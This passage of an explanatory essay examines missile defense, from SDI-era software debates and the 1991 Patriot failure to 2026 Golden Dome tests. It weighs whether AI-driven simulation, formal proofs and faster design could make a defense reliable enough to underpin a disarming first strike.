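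### Golden Dome's tests in 2026

The Golden Dome program held two large tests in 2026, including one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. Guetlein called the White Sands test the country's most complex integrated missile defense test to date and said several agencies had put it together in under six months. He told Aerospace America that it was "a fraction" of what the program must do by 2028.

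The targets were drones and cruise missiles. In a statement quoted by The Debrief, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that an autonomous system and a directed-energy weapon had defeated all of them. A network that can find and assign targets by itself would be useful against ICBMs too, but the announced results don't show whether a defense could tell a warhead from a decoy in space or reach a missile during boost. According to DefenseScoop, the next tests are supposed to be bigger and more complex, but they depend on funding for 2027.

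The US plans to hold Golden Dome's first integrated flight test, which would combine its sensors and interceptors, in late 2028, according to Militarnyi's *US Plans First Test of Golden Dome Missile Defense System in 2028*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the program aims to field its first elements by mid-2028. If both dates hold, parts of the defense will enter service before the US has tested them together in flight. The US did something similar with GMD, which it deployed in 2004, and in the next two tests the interceptor did not leave its silo.

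### What combat in 2024–26 shows

Missile defenses have been used far more against shorter-range missiles. According to Collins, Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and more than 200 that October, and attacked again in June 2025 and March 2026. The US fired hundreds of THAAD interceptors and used the newest version of SM-3 in combat for the first time.

These battles are good evidence that ordinary crews can repeatedly destroy ballistic missiles with interceptors, and that different systems can share data during a large attack. They are weaker evidence about defense against ICBMs. A missile fired from Iran at Israel arrives at roughly half the speed of an ICBM warhead, and there is little public evidence that Iran's missiles carried the kind of decoys an ICBM can release in space. The defenders were also protecting a small country from a known direction.

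Israel's missile defenses could also tolerate much more leakage than a defense against nuclear attack could. Satellite images showed about 30 impacts at one Israeli air base after the October 2024 attack. The base kept operating, whereas 30 nuclear warheads could have destroyed the country.

Collins reports that the Navy's ships also received 15 rapid software updates, which drew on lessons from combat in the Red Sea and the defense of Israel. AI could probably make such updates faster. But the engineers were learning from real engagements with an enemy that kept firing similar missiles, while a defense against a large nuclear attack would have to work in its first battle.

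### Software for a battle nobody can rehearse

Computer scientists argued about this problem in the 1980s. In 1985, David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military programs, joined a panel advising SDI on computing and soon resigned. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the program that ran the defense.

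Parnas starts from the premise that engineers can infer less from testing software than from testing most other products. If a bridge holds a heavy truck, it will also hold a slightly lighter one, so a few tests can cover many cases. But a program can handle one input correctly and fail completely on another that is almost identical, and a large program has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

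Large programs usually become reliable because people use them, find the errors and fix them. SDI's software would not have gone through this process. Its designers could not know exactly what the attack would look like, the computers and sensors would come under fire, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas accepted that a defense with a few small errors might still work well, but he argued that nobody could rule out an error that would disable all of it.

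The panel's remaining members, known as the Eastport Group, thought the software was feasible if the defense had the right structure. They criticized plans for one tightly connected system and proposed groups of weapons that would fight largely on their own. Engineers could then test one group and use the results to estimate how the groups would perform together. Brilliant Pebbles later extended this idea to individual interceptors, each designed to operate almost independently. Parnas replied that the Eastport Group's weapon groups would still have to share information and would affect each other in battle. If they all ran the same program, they would also share its errors.

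Solomon Buchsbaum, a Bell Laboratories executive, pointed to the American telephone network, which ran on huge programs and rarely failed. But the network was in use every day, so its engineers could continually look for faults. Even so, an error in a routine update crippled AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours in January 1990.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment mostly agreed with Parnas. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), it saw a significant chance that the defense would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

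A much simpler defense failed in this way in February 1991. A Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error had put its clock off by a third of a second. An incoming Scud missile travels more than half a kilometer in that time. The radar searched the wrong place, so the battery never fired, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

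### What simulation and proofs could add

AI has weakened part of Parnas's case. Programmers could never imagine every attack, but AI could play the attacker in millions of simulated battles and look for attacks that break the defense. It could also rewrite faulty code and rerun all the battles overnight. Testing would probably reveal many errors that once would have stayed hidden until a war.

But a simulation can include only what its designers know or think of. The vibration that made GMD's kill vehicle fail in December 2010 came from hardware behavior that ground testing had missed. An enemy's decoys are even harder to model. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that rivals have every reason to hide the data that machine learning would need. They could even put misleading features into their own missile tests, knowing the US would be watching.

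Machine-checked proofs can cover every case within a stated set of conditions, which testing can't. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaved exactly as its specification required. Proving its roughly 8,700 lines of code correct took around 20 person-years. Some estimates put SDI's software at ten million lines, which at the same rate would have taken about 23,000 person-years. AI systems already write formal proofs of difficult mathematics, and they might make a proof of that size feasible.

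But a proof guarantees a result only when its assumptions hold. Suppose engineers prove that the software will assign an interceptor to every threatening object within two seconds, as long as there are no more than 100 objects. The proof would be correct, but it would not cover the earlier example of ten missiles that release 210 objects. Similarly, the Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only hours at a time. A proof based on that assumption could have missed the fault at Dhahran.

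Discrimination is the hardest part to prove anything useful about. Engineers can specify exactly what a computer's memory should do, but they can't exactly describe every object that might contain a warhead. A proof could show that small changes in a sensor reading never change a classifier's output, but not that the output is correct.

So proofs could greatly reduce the risk of ordinary programming errors, a large part of what worried Parnas. They would not remove the risk that the real attack differs from the one the engineers modeled. If the model has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and the defense fails whenever it is, a simulated success rate of 99% gives a real one of about 94%. Improving the simulated rate to 99.9% would raise the real one only to about 95%.

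### How quickly an attacker could respond

An attacker's easiest responses take much less time than building a new defense.

| Response | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hide mobile launchers under mesh tunnels | Weeks to months | Pimpale's estimate |
| Load stored warheads onto submarines | Months | Estimate for Russia |
| Dig about 300 silos | Three years | China, from about 2020 |
| Load stored warheads onto ICBMs | Several years | Estimate for Russia |
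| Develop a faster-burning ICBM | Five and a half years | North Korea, 2017 to 2023 |
| Develop a new heavy ICBM | 15 years | Russia's Sarmat |

The North Korean figure is the time between the first flights of the liquid-propellant Hwasong-15 and the solid-propellant Hwasong-18. A missile that burned out in under a minute might take longer to develop. Good decoys are harder to date because countries develop them in secret, and Russia and China probably have some already.

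The defender gets a window of advantage if it finishes building before the attacker's response takes effect. The window lasts as long as the attacker takes to notice and respond, minus the time the defender spends building in view. Suppose the US builds an orbital defense in three years, and a rival notices after six months. If the rival needs five and a half years to develop faster-burning missiles, the US has a three-year window. If the rival can instead overwhelm the defense in three years by filling new silos in one region, the window lasts six months. If construction takes ten years, the rival finishes either response long before the defense is ready.

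AI-accelerated research could widen the window by hiding the early work. In a normal program, other countries can see what is coming from years of contracts, budget hearings and prototypes. If AI did most of the design in secret, the first clear sign might be a factory or a series of launches. A software update to existing interceptors might give no sign, although the US has only 44 of them.

### Whether the country with better AI would adapt faster

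Pimpale accepts that rivals would respond, but expects the country with better AI to stay ahead of their countermeasures. Pimpale estimates that this country could go from a sufficient lead in AI to a disarming first strike in two to five years. Pimpale adds that cheap AI labor would make an arms race increasingly lopsided, whereas past races often ended because both sides found them too expensive.

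How much faster design helps the US keep up with new decoys depends on how long each response takes to build, test and install. Suppose a rival can introduce a new decoy every 12 months, and the US needs 25 months to respond: one to notice the change, 12 to design a response, and 12 to build, test and install it. If AI cuts the design work to one month, the response still takes 14 months, and the US falls behind. If the response also requires only new software, which takes two months to test and install, the total drops to four months, and the US keeps up easily.

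Pimpale's claim is therefore most convincing for software fixes to countermeasures that the US has already seen. It is weaker when the fix requires a new sensor or thousands of new satellites, and it doesn't cover decoys that the rival keeps hidden until a war.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a rival would need equally good AI. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani noted low-tech ways of hiding mobile launchers, such as covering roads with netting or building decoys. But they don't think a rival is certain to adapt. Winter-Levy cited research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to respond when the US Navy became good at tracking its submarines between the 1960s and 1980s. They also allow that AI could progress too fast for a rival to respond, creating dangerous periods.

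### How certain a leader would have to be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main argument is about the decision to use such an advantage. A country that strikes first must destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once and stop whatever survives. It can't rehearse the attack, and missing one submarine could be disastrous. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. The president would have to believe them and be sure enough to risk the country by acting on it.

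Flight tests could not provide that much certainty. If one Russian submarine with 64 warheads survived, the defense would need to stop each warhead about 99.92% of the time to have a 95% chance of stopping them all. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take more than 3,700 tests without a failure. The US could instead test single interceptors and calculate the effect of firing several at each warhead, but that calculation would hold only if the interceptors didn't share a hidden fault. A president would have to rely on the engineers' models for whatever the tests couldn't show.

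Some leaders might settle for less. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing school of thought, "damage limitation," whose supporters see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. A leader who believed that nuclear war was unavoidable might reason the same way. But many scholars argue that even a small surviving force would do so much damage that the difference hardly matters. Leaders have also been cautious in the past. In the late 1940s, when only the US had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

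A rival can't test its missiles against the American defense, so it might make concessions because of a defense that would have failed. Pimpale considers this possibility, in which the leading country shows its strength openly and the rival gives in without a war. But the rival would also have to be nearly sure that none of its weapons would get through, and it could use the years of construction to make it more likely that some would.

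The argument is much weaker for a defense that the US holds only as insurance. A president doesn't need to trust GMD completely to fire it at a North Korean missile that is already on its way, because not firing would be worse.
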